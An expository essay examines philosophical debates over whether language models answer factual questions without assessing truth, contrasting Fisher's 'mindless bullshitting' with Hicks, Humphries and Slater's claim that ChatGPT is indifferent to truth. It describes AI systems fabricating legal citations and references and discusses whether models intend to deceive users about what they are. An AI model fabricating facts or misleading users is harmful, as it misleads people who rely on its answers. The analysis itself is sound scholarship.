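# Whether language models answer factual questions without first assessing truth

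## How a language model answers a factual question, and what is claimed about it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around these models, and people use them to look up facts such as a capital city, a drug dose or the author of a book. Many of the answers are true, but the false ones usually read just as smoothly. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, philosophers have argued about how to describe the way these systems behave. In 2024 the philosopher Sarah Fisher proposed that a model left to predict the next word answers factual questions without first assessing whether its answers are true. Judging her proposal requires some knowledge of how the model works and of what it takes to assess something.

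### From the question to the answer

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. It traces the steps from a user typing a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* to the model's reply. A question such as "What is the capital of France?" would go through the same steps.

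The software first places the question in a longer text, after a system prompt, which is a standing instruction from the developer, for instance to answer concisely and correctly. It then splits the whole text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an index number. Most English words are single tokens, but words in other languages are split more often. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a twelve-word German title that becomes 27 tokens. The model then replaces each index number with an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that represents the token's meaning. The layers of the network process these lists and produce a probability for each token that could come next.

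In an invented example, "Paris" gets a probability of 0.90, "The" gets 0.08, "Lyon" gets 0.001, and all other tokens share the remainder. The program then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often a less probable token is picked. The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. If it picked "The", then "capital", "of", "France", "is" and "Paris" will very likely follow, one per round. The loop ends when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

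The model assigns probabilities to tokens, not to the truth of claims. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" give the user the same information, but their first tokens compete for probability, and one of those tokens, "The", is neither true nor false. No step in the loop checks the finished sentence against a source such as an atlas. If the model happens to sample "Lyon", that word is added to the text and the next prediction builds on it. Fisher's proposal rests on this feature of the process. However, this outline does not cover what happens inside the network's layers before the probabilities come out, so it cannot rule out that something there might deserve to count as assessing truth.

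### Pretraining, post-training and finished products

"Paris" gets its high number because of training, which has two broad phases. In pretraining, developers feed the network a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, and have it predict each token from those before it. Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released model, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the actual next token more likely. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to the mathematician Claude Shannon's parlour game, in which one player guesses a hidden passage letter by letter and the other supplies the right letter after each wrong guess.

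A network that gets good at predicting text has to absorb a lot about the world. It can reliably complete the sentence "'A Room of One's Own' was written by" only if it has learned who wrote the book. Web text also contains many quizzes and lists of frequently asked questions, so a question is likely to be followed by an answer, and the likely answer to a question about the capital of France is "Paris". But pretraining corrects the network's predictions to match the text, whether or not the text is true.

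A base model, which has only been pretrained, is a poor assistant because it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. When researchers asked an early version of GPT to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it continued with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Given the question about France, a base model might well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", as in a list of quiz questions.

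Post-training turns the base model into one that responds to prompts. One part of it, instruction tuning, continues next-token prediction on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The preferred response only has to be judged better than the other, so it may be false. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, about whether ketchup is a smoothie, the response preferred over "Yes" includes the false statement that Americans call every processed food in a bottle a smoothie.

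Developers now usually add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains the model on tasks that a program can mark. For arithmetic problems, the mark depends on whether the answer is correct, so correctness does affect training at this stage. For other tasks, the program checks only form, such as whether an essay contains certain keywords.

None of this changes the basic operation. A post-trained model answers the question about France by predicting tokens, just as the base model would have continued it, and post-training has altered which tokens are probable. (Words such as "answer" and "predict" are themselves borrowed from human activity; Jurafsky and Martin keep them as a convenient shorthand and warn against reading much into them.)

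The products people use in 2026 often do more than run this loop once from question to reply. Many models are trained, in post-training, to generate intermediate reasoning before they answer. Many can also generate search commands. Other software then runs the search and adds the results to the text the model uses to make its next prediction. In one example from the textbook, the question is what, besides the Apple Remote, can control the program that the remote first worked with. The model searches for the remote and finds that the program was Front Row. A search for "Front Row" fails, but a search for "Front Row (software)" returns a page with the answer, the function keys of a keyboard.

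An answer produced this way has a source, unlike the answer "Paris" from the bare loop. Fisher's claim is about the bare loop and does not automatically apply to a product that searches. Some of the disagreement over whether chatbots care about truth arises because people have different systems in mind.

### Propositions, assertions and bullshit

A proposition is what a declarative sentence says. "Paris is the capital of France" and its French translation express the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on propositions uses a working definition in which they are the things that different people can all believe or doubt, and the things that are true or false in the first instance. Something is truth-apt if it can be judged true or false. "There is beer in the fridge" is truth-apt, but a question about the beer or an order to put some in is not.

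To assert something is to claim that it is the case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*. This act is distinct from the proposition asserted. The philosopher C. S. Peirce pointed out that the same proposition can be affirmed, denied, doubted or put as a question. The logician Gottlob Frege made a similar point with conditionals. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" says the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is. So a sentence can express a true or false proposition without anyone asserting it, and this may well be the case for sentences a machine produces.

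Whether truth matters also depends on what the user wants. A prompt is fact-seeking if the user wants reliable information. The question about France is normally fact-seeking, but a request for a bedtime story in which Lyon is the capital is not, so the story's false geography is not an error. Engineers call a false or invented statement a hallucination when a model presents it as fact in response to a fact-seeking prompt. The term describes the output, so a true answer cannot be a hallucination, however the model produced it.

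Philosophers in this debate have borrowed the term "bullshit" from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose essay on it dates from 1986. In *On Bullshit*, Frankfurt (2005) says its essence is "indifference to how things really are". One of his examples is a Fourth of July orator who speaks of a great and blessed country whose founders, under divine guidance, made a new beginning for mankind. (Frankfurt introduces the speech as "humbug", which he treats as a politer word for much the same thing.) The orator is not lying, because he is not trying to give his listeners beliefs about American history that he thinks are false. He does not much care what they believe about it. He wants them to think of him as a patriot with deep feelings.

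To lead people away from the truth, a liar must think he knows what it is and shape his falsehood around it. A bullshitter picks out or makes up whatever suits his purpose, regardless of whether it is true, so what he says may turn out to be true. Frankfurt thought this made bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lying, since the liar at least pays attention to the facts he is hiding.

Fisher takes a summary of Frankfurt's view from the philosopher Andreas Stokke, in four conditions:

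1. The bullshitter is indifferent to whether what she says is true or false.
2. She is indifferent to what her audience believes.
3. She intends to deceive the audience into thinking that she is not bullshitting.
4. Bullshitting and lying are incompatible.

The orator meets all four conditions, but critics have offered counterexamples to each one. Frankfurt himself later accepted that a person can lie while being indifferent to the truth, which contradicts the fourth. For language models, the more pressing problem is that the first three conditions involve attitudes or intentions, and it is far from obvious that a model has either.

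### What Fisher claims, and the questions inside it

Fisher responds with a definition that doesn't depend on attitudes. She defines "mindless bullshitting" as answering a fact-seeking prompt with propositional content without having assessed whether that content is true or false. She claims that language models do this whenever they perform unconstrained next-word prediction. One could accept her definition but hold that models do assess the truth of their output, in which case the label would not apply to them.

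In a 2024 paper, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater call language models "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs". The paper's abstract appears in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) goes further and treats AI systems as agents capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense.

All of these raise the question of whether a model's answer is an assertion. *Bullshit Assertion*, a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of Assertion*, reads Frankfurt as holding that bullshit, like a lie, is a dishonest assertion. If that is right, a system that cannot assert cannot bullshit either, at least in the original sense. Yet *Chatbot apologies* (2025) presents the charge of bullshit as fitting well with the view that chatbots cannot make genuine assertions. These two positions are hard to reconcile unless "bullshit" means something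 different when applied to machines than when applied to human speakers. Fisher's phrase "issuing propositional content" avoids the problem, since it requires only that the words express something true or false, whether or not anyone has claimed it.

Whether anything assessed the answer's truth depends partly on what happens inside the model and partly on what counts as assessment. Looking the answer up clearly counts. It is less clear whether it counts if the network's internal activity differs between true and false sentences and that difference affects which tokens come out, or if training has only made true continuations probable on well-documented subjects. Someone who counts the last case as assessment will think Fisher is wrong about nearly every easy question, while someone who requires a separate check against a source will think she is right about every answer that the bare loop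 produces, including "Paris".

If nothing assessed the answer, the fault could lie in the answer or in the process that produced it. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing. What is wrong with a counterfeit is "not what it is like, but how it ...". On that view, a true answer can still be defective because of its origin. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose alternative *Chatbot apologies* mentions, looked for the defect in the content of what someone says, not in the intent behind it. If a user asks for the capital of France and gets "Paris", the answer could be faulted on Frankfurt's view but not on Cohen's.

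An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. "Paris" from the bare loop is true, and on Fisher's account unassessed. If the user asks for the capital of Germany and the model searches, finds a page last revised in 1985, and replies "Bonn", the answer is false because the page is out of date, but the model did check. Fisher would not call this bullshitting, because under her definition an attempt at verification is enough, even if it fails. Assertion and assessment can also occur separately. The orator asserts a great deal without checking any of it, and a newspaper fact-checker may spend an hour assessing a sentence that she never asserts. A person can also agree with Fisher that nothing assessed "Paris" before it appeared and still see nothing wrong with the answer.

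## The view that language models are indifferent to truth

Commentators were calling ChatGPT a bullshitter within weeks of its release. Fisher (2024) quotes one of them, Ethan Mollick, who called it "a consummate bullshitter" and added that he meant the word in a technical sense. The most influential version of the charge is "ChatGPT is bullshit", a June 2024 paper by Hicks, Humphries and Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow. They argue that "bullshit" is the right word for everything a language model produces, including true statements.

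### What developers build the models to do

Hicks and his co-authors begin their argument with what language models are designed to do. They take a model's main goal, if it has one at all, to be producing humanlike text. People mostly talk to achieve other things, such as getting food, keeping friends or finishing a project, whereas a language model has no such projects.

Proponents of this view grant that a probable sentence is often true. If the people who wrote the training text were right more often than chance, true continuations will tend to be more probable than false ones. But human bullshitters also say many true things, since some truth makes their talk convincing, so a good record of accuracy does not show that accuracy was the aim.

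On this view, some notorious failures look less like malfunctions. In 2023 a lawyer prepared a brief with ChatGPT, and Judge P. Kevin Castel found that it contained "bogus judicial decisions, with bogus quotes and bogus internal citations". When researchers asked ChatGPT for evidence for some biological claims, it produced five references to papers that didn't exist, with identification numbers that belonged to unrelated papers. Hicks and his co-authors think the program's purpose is to imitate, and these were good imitations of citations.

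"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that connecting a model to a reliable source probably changes little. A model trained on a database will produce text that resembles the database, but it may not reproduce the information. A model that queries the database instead still writes the query by predicting tokens, so it may ask for the wrong thing or garble the result. The paper cites tests from 2023 in which access to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha improved ChatGPT's answers only moderately. This is the most dated part of the paper, because the tests are weak evidence about today's ordinary chatbots, which come with search and other tools. The argument from design does not need those tests, though. On the paper's view, a model could use a database very successfully and still be using it only to make its text more convincing.

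### Why "lying" and "hallucinating" do not fit

On the traditional definition, a person lies by telling someone something they believe is false, intending that person to believe it. Lying therefore requires a belief about the facts and an intention to mislead, so a model without beliefs or intentions cannot lie. If a model does have intentions, and they match its design, it intends to produce convincing text, whether or not that text is true.

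In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, which restates their view for general readers, the three philosophers object to "hallucinating" for a different reason. Their example is the dagger that Macbeth sees floating toward him. His eyesight normally connects him with the world, but this time it has failed. A language model has no senses that could fail, and nothing unusual happens when it gives a false answer, since the same loop produces both "Lyon" and "Paris". They reject "confabulation" on similar grounds. Psychologists use that term for filling a gap in memory with invention, so it suggests that the model invents things only where its memory runs out.

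They also think using the wrong word does practical harm. Someone who believes the model misperceives the world will try to give it better inputs, an approach they say has had limited success. In Scientific American, they warn that treating the program as an agent can shift blame away from the people who wrote or used it.

The point about the shared process is hard to dispute, at least for the bare loop, and it counts against picturing the model as a truthful witness with occasional lapses. It does not count against engineers who use "hallucination" only as a label for a false output, because they make no claim about perception. OpenAI uses the word this way in a definition that Wyatt quotes in *Output first*, the slides of a talk on this debate.

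### Soft and hard bullshit

In most of Frankfurt's essay, indifference to truth seems to be enough to make a statement bullshit. But in a passage that Language Log reproduces, he writes that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", meaning what he is doing when he speaks. Some of Frankfurt's own examples do not meet this requirement. When Fania Pascal told her friend, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that she felt like a dog that had just been run over, she was presumably not trying to mislead him about how much she knew about such dogs. Advertisers who suggested that Marlboro smokers were as brave as cowboys did not pretend to believe it, and the public expects advertisers to say such things.

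Hicks, Humphries and Slater therefore treat bullshit as a genus with two species:

- **Bullshit** is any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
- **Soft bullshit** is bullshit produced without the intention to mislead the hearer about the speaker's agenda.
- **Hard bullshit** is bullshit produced with that intention.

The Fourth of July orator produces hard bullshit because he wants to pass for a patriot. In *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, a recorded explanation of the paper, Humphries gives the similar example of politicians who praise their country to seem principled when they really want power.

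The argument that models produce at least the soft kind applies whether or not they have intentions. A model without intentions does not intend to convey truths. If a model does have intentions, they match its design, which is to produce convincing text, so it does not intend to convey truths either. In both cases, on this argument, the model is indifferent to whether its output is true.

The conclusion needs slightly more than this. A liar also does not intend to convey truths, yet he is not indifferent to them, so the argument must also rule out an intention to hide the truth. What they say about lying can fill that gap. The phrase "at least soft" is also imprecise. The two definitions exclude each other, so a model that intended to mislead people about its agenda would produce hard bullshit and no soft bullshit. The claim must be that the output is bullshit in either case, and that it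 is soft bullshit if it is not hard.

If the model has no intentions, the argument works only on a negative reading of indifference. Fisher explains that, on this reading, a speaker is indifferent to anything she has no attitude toward. Suppose a host offers two guests tea or coffee. One has considered the choice and doesn't mind which he gets, and the other is asleep on the sofa. The first guest is indifferent in a positive sense, while the sleeper is indifferent only in the negative sense, as a mindless program is to truth. Fisher notes that one could insist that indifference requires the positive attitude, but she grants the negative reading for the sake of argument.

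Rocks also lack attitudes, but Hicks and his co-authors agree that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter, because a rock produces no text. A book can contain bullshit, but it did not compose its own sentences. ChatGPT composes meaningful sentences that look like a person's replies, and its developers designed it to make them convincing. On this account, the missing attitude matters only when something also produces an utterance. Fisher doubts that a program without intentions can say anything in the required sense, but her own definition avoids this difficulty.

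### The case for the hard kind

Whether models also produce hard bullshit depends on whether they have intentions, or something close enough. Humphries does not believe the wilder claims about machine minds, but he thinks that if they were true, the charge against the models would be more serious, because a program with real intentions would intend its text to look as if a person had written it, and so would intend to deceive.

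Hicks and his co-authors also try to reach this result without assuming that ChatGPT has a humanlike mind. Training resembles artificial selection, and some philosophers of mind use selection and function to partly explain how human and animal mental states can be directed at things. If ChatGPT has anything like an intention on such a theory, it is to pass for an ordinary conversational partner. Hicks and his co-authors also appeal to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and wants. They argue that crediting ChatGPT with a desire to tell the truth leads to bad predictions, and that its mistakes are easier to foresee if we credit it with the aims of a hard bullshitter.

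Hicks and his co-authors' own treatment of advertisers counts against calling ChatGPT's output hard bullshit. If advertisers do not mislead the public about their agenda, because people know what advertising is, then a chatbot does not mislead a user who knows that she is typing to a program. The label fits better when the reader does not know that a program wrote the text. A student who hands in a generated essay wants the marker to believe that an attentive person wrote it, and may not care much whether its claims are true. Hicks and his co-authors discuss this case and call the student the bullshitter and ChatGPT a "bullshit machine". They hold that someone tries to deceive the reader at some point in the process, and that this justifies calling the output hard bullshit whether or not the program has intentions. That may be right about the essay, but it is much less plausible about a reply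 to someone who opened ChatGPT to look up a capital city.

### Why "The capital of France is Paris" counts

On these definitions, an answer can be bullshit even if it is true. If a user asks for the capital of France and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris", that sentence is bullshit because the model had no concern for its truth. The three philosophers accept this consequence, and write in Scientific American that ChatGPT is bullshitting "even when it says true things".

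Hicks and his co-authors would apply the label even to a model that looks the answer up. It covers the model that searched and replied "Bonn", and it would also cover one that found a current page and replied "Berlin". Fisher would apply it to neither model.

Wyatt infers that "utterance" in the definition presumably means an assertion. A person who asks a question is indifferent to its truth, because questions are neither true nor false, but that does not make the question bullshit. The definition would then also exclude a bedtime story about Lyon, since the storyteller does not assert it, but would still cover all answers to factual questions, provided that they are assertions.

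A label that covers every such answer cannot help users decide which ones to trust. Hicks and his co-authors want users to be wary of relying on any of them. That was good advice about legal citations in 2023, but it is hard to take seriously as advice about the capital of France. The definitions give no reason to treat the two cases differently.

### The objection from motive

In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Andrew Routledge (2025), a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, argues that the negative reading defeats the moral purpose of Frankfurt's concept. Social institutions depend on respect for truth, and the bullshitter threatens that respect by pursuing an ulterior motive without regard to what is true. Without such a motive, in his view, the concept no longer makes sense. An actor rehearsing a script and a singer performing a song are indifferent to the truth of their words,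 but they aren't bullshitting. Chatbots, he says, have no truth-threatening motives either. They have biases, but a biased speaker need not be indifferent to truth.

Frankfurt's remark about the bullshitter's "enterprise" gives this objection some support as a reading of Frankfurt. But Hicks and his co-authors could stop claiming to follow Frankfurt closely and still defend soft bullshit as a useful concept.

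Their best defence is that the actor escapes the charge for a reason unrelated to motive. An actor who says that something is rotten in the state of Denmark is not offering anyone information about Denmark, and nobody in the theatre thinks he is. If the definition covers only assertions, as Wyatt suggests, the actor was never a counterexample. A better test would be a speaker who does answer factual questions but has no ulterior motive, such as a station clerk who gives each passenger whatever platform number comes into his head. He gains nothing by it and does not care how he comes across. "Bullshit" still seems a fair word for what he tells them, and the passengers miss their trains just as they would if he had a motive. The paper describes a similar figure, someone who talks for the sake of talking with no thought for the truth, and argues that such a person is as dangerous, in the ways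 that worried Frankfurt, as a deceptive bullshitter.

They could also look for the motive in the people around the program, such as a student who wants a good mark. This works for some uses but cannot support a claim about every output, because a user who asks for the capital of France just to learn it has no ulterior motive.

So the concept can still apply without a motive, though Routledge is right that it then loses much of its moral force. Humphries himself describes the soft kind as less malevolent than the hard. In a longer treatment, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) also argues that the view has implausible implications and that earlier critics, including Fisher, had not fully answered it on its own terms.

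### The objection from the capacity to care

The clerk is still to blame, but partly because he could have cared enough to check the timetable. According to Wyatt, Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) argue that a human bullshitter is unconcerned about the truth of certain things he says but remains capable of concern, whereas it is highly contentious whether a language model has that capacity. Comparing the two treats the model as more like a person than anyone has shown it to be. Gunkel and Coghlan would rather judge the outputs by their flaws, without considering the model's state of mind.

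Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, even metaphorically, because the human mind is the wrong model for understanding their mistakes. Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, complains that recent accounts conclude too quickly that the models are bullshitting. According to a summary on the website that reproduces his abstract, he allows that their outputs may resemble bullshit but denies that the models have a bullshitter's intentions and aims.

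Hicks, Humphries and Slater can reply that calling an answer soft bullshit attributes no mental state to the model. Their argument in Scientific American assumes that ChatGPT cannot care, so a critic who doubts its capacity to care is accepting their premise. They even recommend the term "bullshit machine" as a remedy for the ELIZA effect, the tendency to attribute human features to computer programs. And a person who relies on an answer is no better off with an informant who cannot care than with one who does not, since she could at least urge an indifferent clerk to check the answer.

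If this defence is right that an utterance and a lack of concern for truth are enough, then a talking calculator that says "seven times eight is fifty-six" is bullshitting, which hardly anyone would accept. Routledge makes a related point with a compass, which has no understanding of north but helps people find it. The natural answer is that engineers built the calculator to give correct results, while developers built the language model to give plausible ones. That is reasonable, but it bases the charge of bullshitting on the model's design rather than on its inability to care, which the calculator shares.

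The claim that language models are indifferent to truth by design has to be checked for each model. It fits a base model well but is less secure for a model that developers have also trained with verifiable rewards. Gunkel and Coghlan object, in Wyatt's account, that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so calling them wholly indifferent is misleading. Hicks and his co-authors could answer that such training only changes which text counts as convincing. But they would then need to explain why the same argument does not apply to the calculator, which engineers also adjusted until it gave correct answers.

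## The view that an unchecked model answers without assessing truth

In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher argues that a language model can bullshit but need not, depending on how people have built the system. Her version of the charge depends on what happens to an answer before the user sees it, so it can explain why nobody thinks a talking calculator bullshits, even though the calculator cares no more about truth than a chatbot does. Fisher had already submitted the paper when "ChatGPT is bullshit" appeared, and she added her reply to it during peer review.

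### The argument step by step

Fisher does not number her steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. When a model only predicts the next word, it assesses how probable each word is, given the words before it. As far as anyone knows, it does not assess whether the finished sentence is true.
2. On the standard view, a speaker says something only if she has the right kind of intentions. A mindless model has none, so it says nothing, and it cannot be indifferent to the truth of what it says.
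3. The model's sentences still have their ordinary English meaning, and developers designed it to produce them as replies. It therefore issues propositional content, even if it says nothing.
4. If the prompt is fact-seeking, the user wants reliable information, and the content that comes back is truth-apt.
5. With a human speaker, what matters is her attitude to the truth of her words. The counterpart in a mindless system is a verification procedure, which the system either has or lacks.
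6. Unconstrained next-word prediction includes no such procedure. A model that answers a fact-seeking prompt this way is therefore bullshitting, in a sense that requires no mind.

Fisher defines mindless bullshitting as "issuing propositional content in response to fact-seeking prompts" and doing so "without having assessed that content for truth or falsity". This replaces only the first of Frankfurt's four conditions, indifference to truth. Fisher thinks a system without attitudes may automatically meet the second, indifference to the audience's beliefs. Like Hicks and his co-authors in their account of soft bullshit, she does not require an intention to deceive, and she mostly leaves lying aside.

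The change from "saying" to "issuing" is meant to avoid a category mistake. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach can happen to spell "hi", but neither the wind nor the stones have said anything. A model differs because it produces its sentence about Paris in reply to a question about France, and because developers built it to produce such replies. Fisher concedes in a footnote that "say" has a looser use, in which a model says whatever its sentence conventionally means. But bullshitting is something a speaker does, so the looser use does not make the model a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense.

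*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) denies that a model's output has even the propositional content Fisher grants it. It argues that training consists entirely of predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs in the model concern correlations between tokens, and any implicit intention is to predict the missing one. If words need a speaker's communicative intentions to mean anything, the model's output expresses no proposition, and there is nothing to assess for truth. Fisher relies on the conventions of English to supply the meaning. Her critics would still have to explain why a user who reads "Lyon" comes away with a false belief about France, and whatever explains that will probably be enough for her argument.

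Fisher's account of truth-aptness is less convincing. She holds that a model's outputs are truth-apt precisely when they answer fact-seeking prompts, so outputs in a fictional story are not. But "Lyon is the capital of France" expresses a false proposition even in a bedtime story, even if it is not an error there. Fisher could accept this without weakening her position, since her definition already mentions fact-seeking prompts.

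She replaces indifference with a missing checking procedure because people can investigate whether a program has one. Asking whether a mindless program has the right attitudes would probably settle the matter before anyone had looked at the program. *Machine Bullshit* instead keeps Frankfurt's notion of indifference and tries to quantify it with a "Bullshit Index". The two approaches can classify the same system differently, because a chatbot might check its answers and still show little regard for the result.

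The assumption that models are mindless is also less secure than it was in 2024. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) inferred a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and tested whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. He concludes that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs. This is a modest sense of "belief". Fisher's definition would still hold if models had beliefs, because it does not refer to minds, but there would be less reason to prefer it to a definition based on attitudes.

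### How a system could stop bullshitting

Fisher thinks suitable guardrails could stop the bullshitting. In one of several she describes, before releasing a reply, the system compares the model's draft with online content and removes anything anomalous or marks it as doubtful, much as a person might say "I'm not sure, but".

A system could also act earlier, by identifying fact-seeking prompts and keeping them away from free prediction. It might give a standard warning against using language models for factual research, or point to authoritative sources. It could also pass the question to ordinary software, which would return links, a passage quoted from a source, or the result of a calculation.

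Fisher's example is a plug-in that connected ChatGPT to Wolfram|Alpha, a program that computes answers from stored data. ChatGPT reworded the user's question and sent it to Wolfram|Alpha, which translated it into a formal language and computed the answer. To find the distance between two cities, for instance, it could use their coordinates. ChatGPT then worked the result into its reply. Fisher says that when ChatGPT used this process, it was not bullshitting, though she notes that the two systems did not always work together successfully. Hicks and his co-authors conclude that ChatGPT was bullshitting even with the plug-in, because they judge the model by its purpose.

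The last remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up information in an external source while preparing its answer. Fisher writes that bullshitting "would also appear to have been avoided" when the system gives a retrieved proposition instead of generating one freely.

According to Fisher, these systems need only take some account of truth or falsity to avoid the charge of bullshitting, and how well they do so is a separate issue. Their answers can be false and their sources poor, because people who voice a false belief, or a belief based on poor evidence, are not bullshitting.

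Most of these remedies add software around the model without changing the model itself. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, distinguishes the bare model from the whole system. He thinks it at least makes sense to speak of a system having beliefs, although he denies that a simple chatbot has any. Fisher uses "large language model" for both the bare model and the system. When she writes that a model has stopped bullshitting, usually only the system has changed, and the same model would bullshit again without the added software.

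### John Major and the pond

In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the British prime minister from 1990 to 1997, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident. ChatGPT placed it in the summer of 1992, at a local event or garden party, with a pond probably hidden by foliage. In its account, Major emerged soaked and smiling, photographers captured the scene, and the episode endeared him to the public.

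When she gave ChatGPT the same prompt in November, it replied that there was no widely known or documented incident of this kind. It suggested that she might be misremembering and asked for more details.

Fisher thought ChatGPT seemed to have begun checking its answers some time between the two conversations. Fisher retracts this in a footnote because other users had still obtained false accounts with the same or similar prompts, so the apparent improvement was probably not real. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since 2023, and neither reply shows what a chatbot would answer today. Fisher uses them only to suggest that guardrails are possible.

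They are weak evidence even for that, because sampling is random and an unchanged model could have produced either reply in either month. The November reply also contains no sign of a check. It states that there is no historical record of the fall, but a model can predict those words without searching for a record, as easily as it predicted the garden party. A reader cannot tell from the wording of an answer whether anything assessed it. If nothing checked the denial, it was also mindless bullshitting under Fisher's definition, even if it was correct.

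### Whether prediction rules out assessment

Fisher bases her first step on an outline of how models work, which she qualifies with "as far as we know". She also notes that the later stages of processing are increasingly opaque to the people supervising them. But when she applies her definition, she states without qualification that next-word generation involves no assessment of truth. If there were such an assessment, it would take place in those opaque stages.

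Shanahan gives her some support. He writes that "sequences of words with a propositional form are not special to the model itself", at least not in the way they are to us. This is clearly right about the loop that picks tokens, but it is harder to judge for the network that supplies the probabilities.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, which Fisher recommends as a primer, Millière and Buckner (2024) warn against what they call the Redescription Fallacy, the mistake of arguing that a system cannot have some capacity merely because its workings can be described more simply. A piano can be described as a collection of hammers striking strings, but it still produces harmony. They are discussing whether language models can serve as models of human cognition, but the warning applies here as well. The fact that a network predicts tokens shows that it does not assess truth only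 if no token predictor could assess truth.

A network might register which statements are true, because doing so would help it continue an encyclopedia article. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a summary of their research, Levinstein and Herrmann argue that in many contexts we should expect systems to track truth in order to accomplish other goals. They consider whether models have beliefs to be largely an empirical question. In the paper itself, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), they evaluated two methods of measuring a model's beliefs and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. By contrast, *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) reports that large models are strongly sensitive to truth and that adjusting the relevant internal activity reliably changes what they do. If results like these hold up, Fisher's first step will be false of some models and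 some questions.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that next-token prediction is an incomplete description of a language model's task. They compare two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction alone does not explain why the first is good at answering questions about baseball and bad at answering questions about baking. They also argue that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started adding colours and designing moulds for children. WD-40 is still a water displacer, because its makers never changed the basic product to suit the people who use it as a lubricant. Post-training changes a language model so that it answers questions, which makes it more like Play-Doh.

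Fisher can accept all of this. A model can acquire the function of answering questions without any means of checking the answers, and the training goals that Grzankowski and colleagues mention include satisfying the user and sounding agreeable. Their argument shows that "unconstrained next-word prediction" is a poor description of a finished chatbot, but not that anything in the chatbot assesses truth.

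Just before the definition, Fisher asks whether the model's output "is constrained by available information that would confirm or refute the content". She treats this as the question of whether the model has a built-in verification procedure, but such information can constrain the output without one. She explains elsewhere that ChatGPT gets the capital of France right because sentences naming Paris appear far more often in its training text than sentences naming Berlin. Those sentences confirm the answer, and training on them constrains what the model produces. The bare loop therefore meets the broader condition on easy questions, and fails only if a separate verification procedure is required.

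The same difficulty arises for people. A geography teacher who answers "Paris" from memory checks nothing before she speaks, and nobody would call her a bullshitter. Fisher leaves open whether her definition could apply to human beings. If it does, the teacher's having learned the fact years ago must count as assessing its truth, and anyone who denies that a network's training counts at all then needs an argument.

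### What makes something a check

The remedies also complicate the definition. Checking a draft against a source is clearly assessment, since there is a sentence to test, something to test it against, and a result that affects what the user sees. In retrieval, however, the system finds a relevant passage, and that passage supplies the answer. In the earlier example, the model found an old page and replied "Bonn", but nothing tested whether Bonn was still the capital of Germany.

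Fisher might say that the people who wrote the page had already assessed its truth. But people also wrote the training text and checked some of it, so the same defense would apply to the bare loop. She could also point out that users can open the page a retrieved answer comes from, and editors can correct it. This advantage makes the answer easier for people to check, but it does not mean the system has checked it.

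Fisher says that verbatim passages should ideally come with clearly cited sources, but she would do better to require them. If the system replies that a page from 1985 gives Bonn as the capital, it has confirmed what it tells the user, because it has found the page. If it answers only "Bonn", it makes a claim that finding the page does not confirm. Fisher's contrast between retrieved and freely generated answers is also a matter of degree, since a model that searches usually still predicts the words of its reply.

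Wolfram|Alpha does not test a draft either. It computes a distance from coordinates, and different coordinates would give a different distance. That seems enough to clear it, and the talking calculator, of answering without assessing truth, because Fisher's wider wording requires that facts constrain the output. Her remedies fit that wording, but her charge against the bare loop needs the narrower one, which requires testing a draft.

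Fisher's tolerance of bad sources also needs a limit. Suppose a company compares every draft with its own advertising brochure and blocks any draft the brochure contradicts. The brochure does not cover most subjects, so nearly every draft gets through. Fisher's analogy with people who rely on poor evidence does not help here, because their belief in what they say excuses them, and a mindless system has no beliefs. She also writes that the attempt at verification is what matters. A system without intentions attempts nothing, so the attempt would have to be the developers', and a company that installs a check for show has not tried to verify anything.

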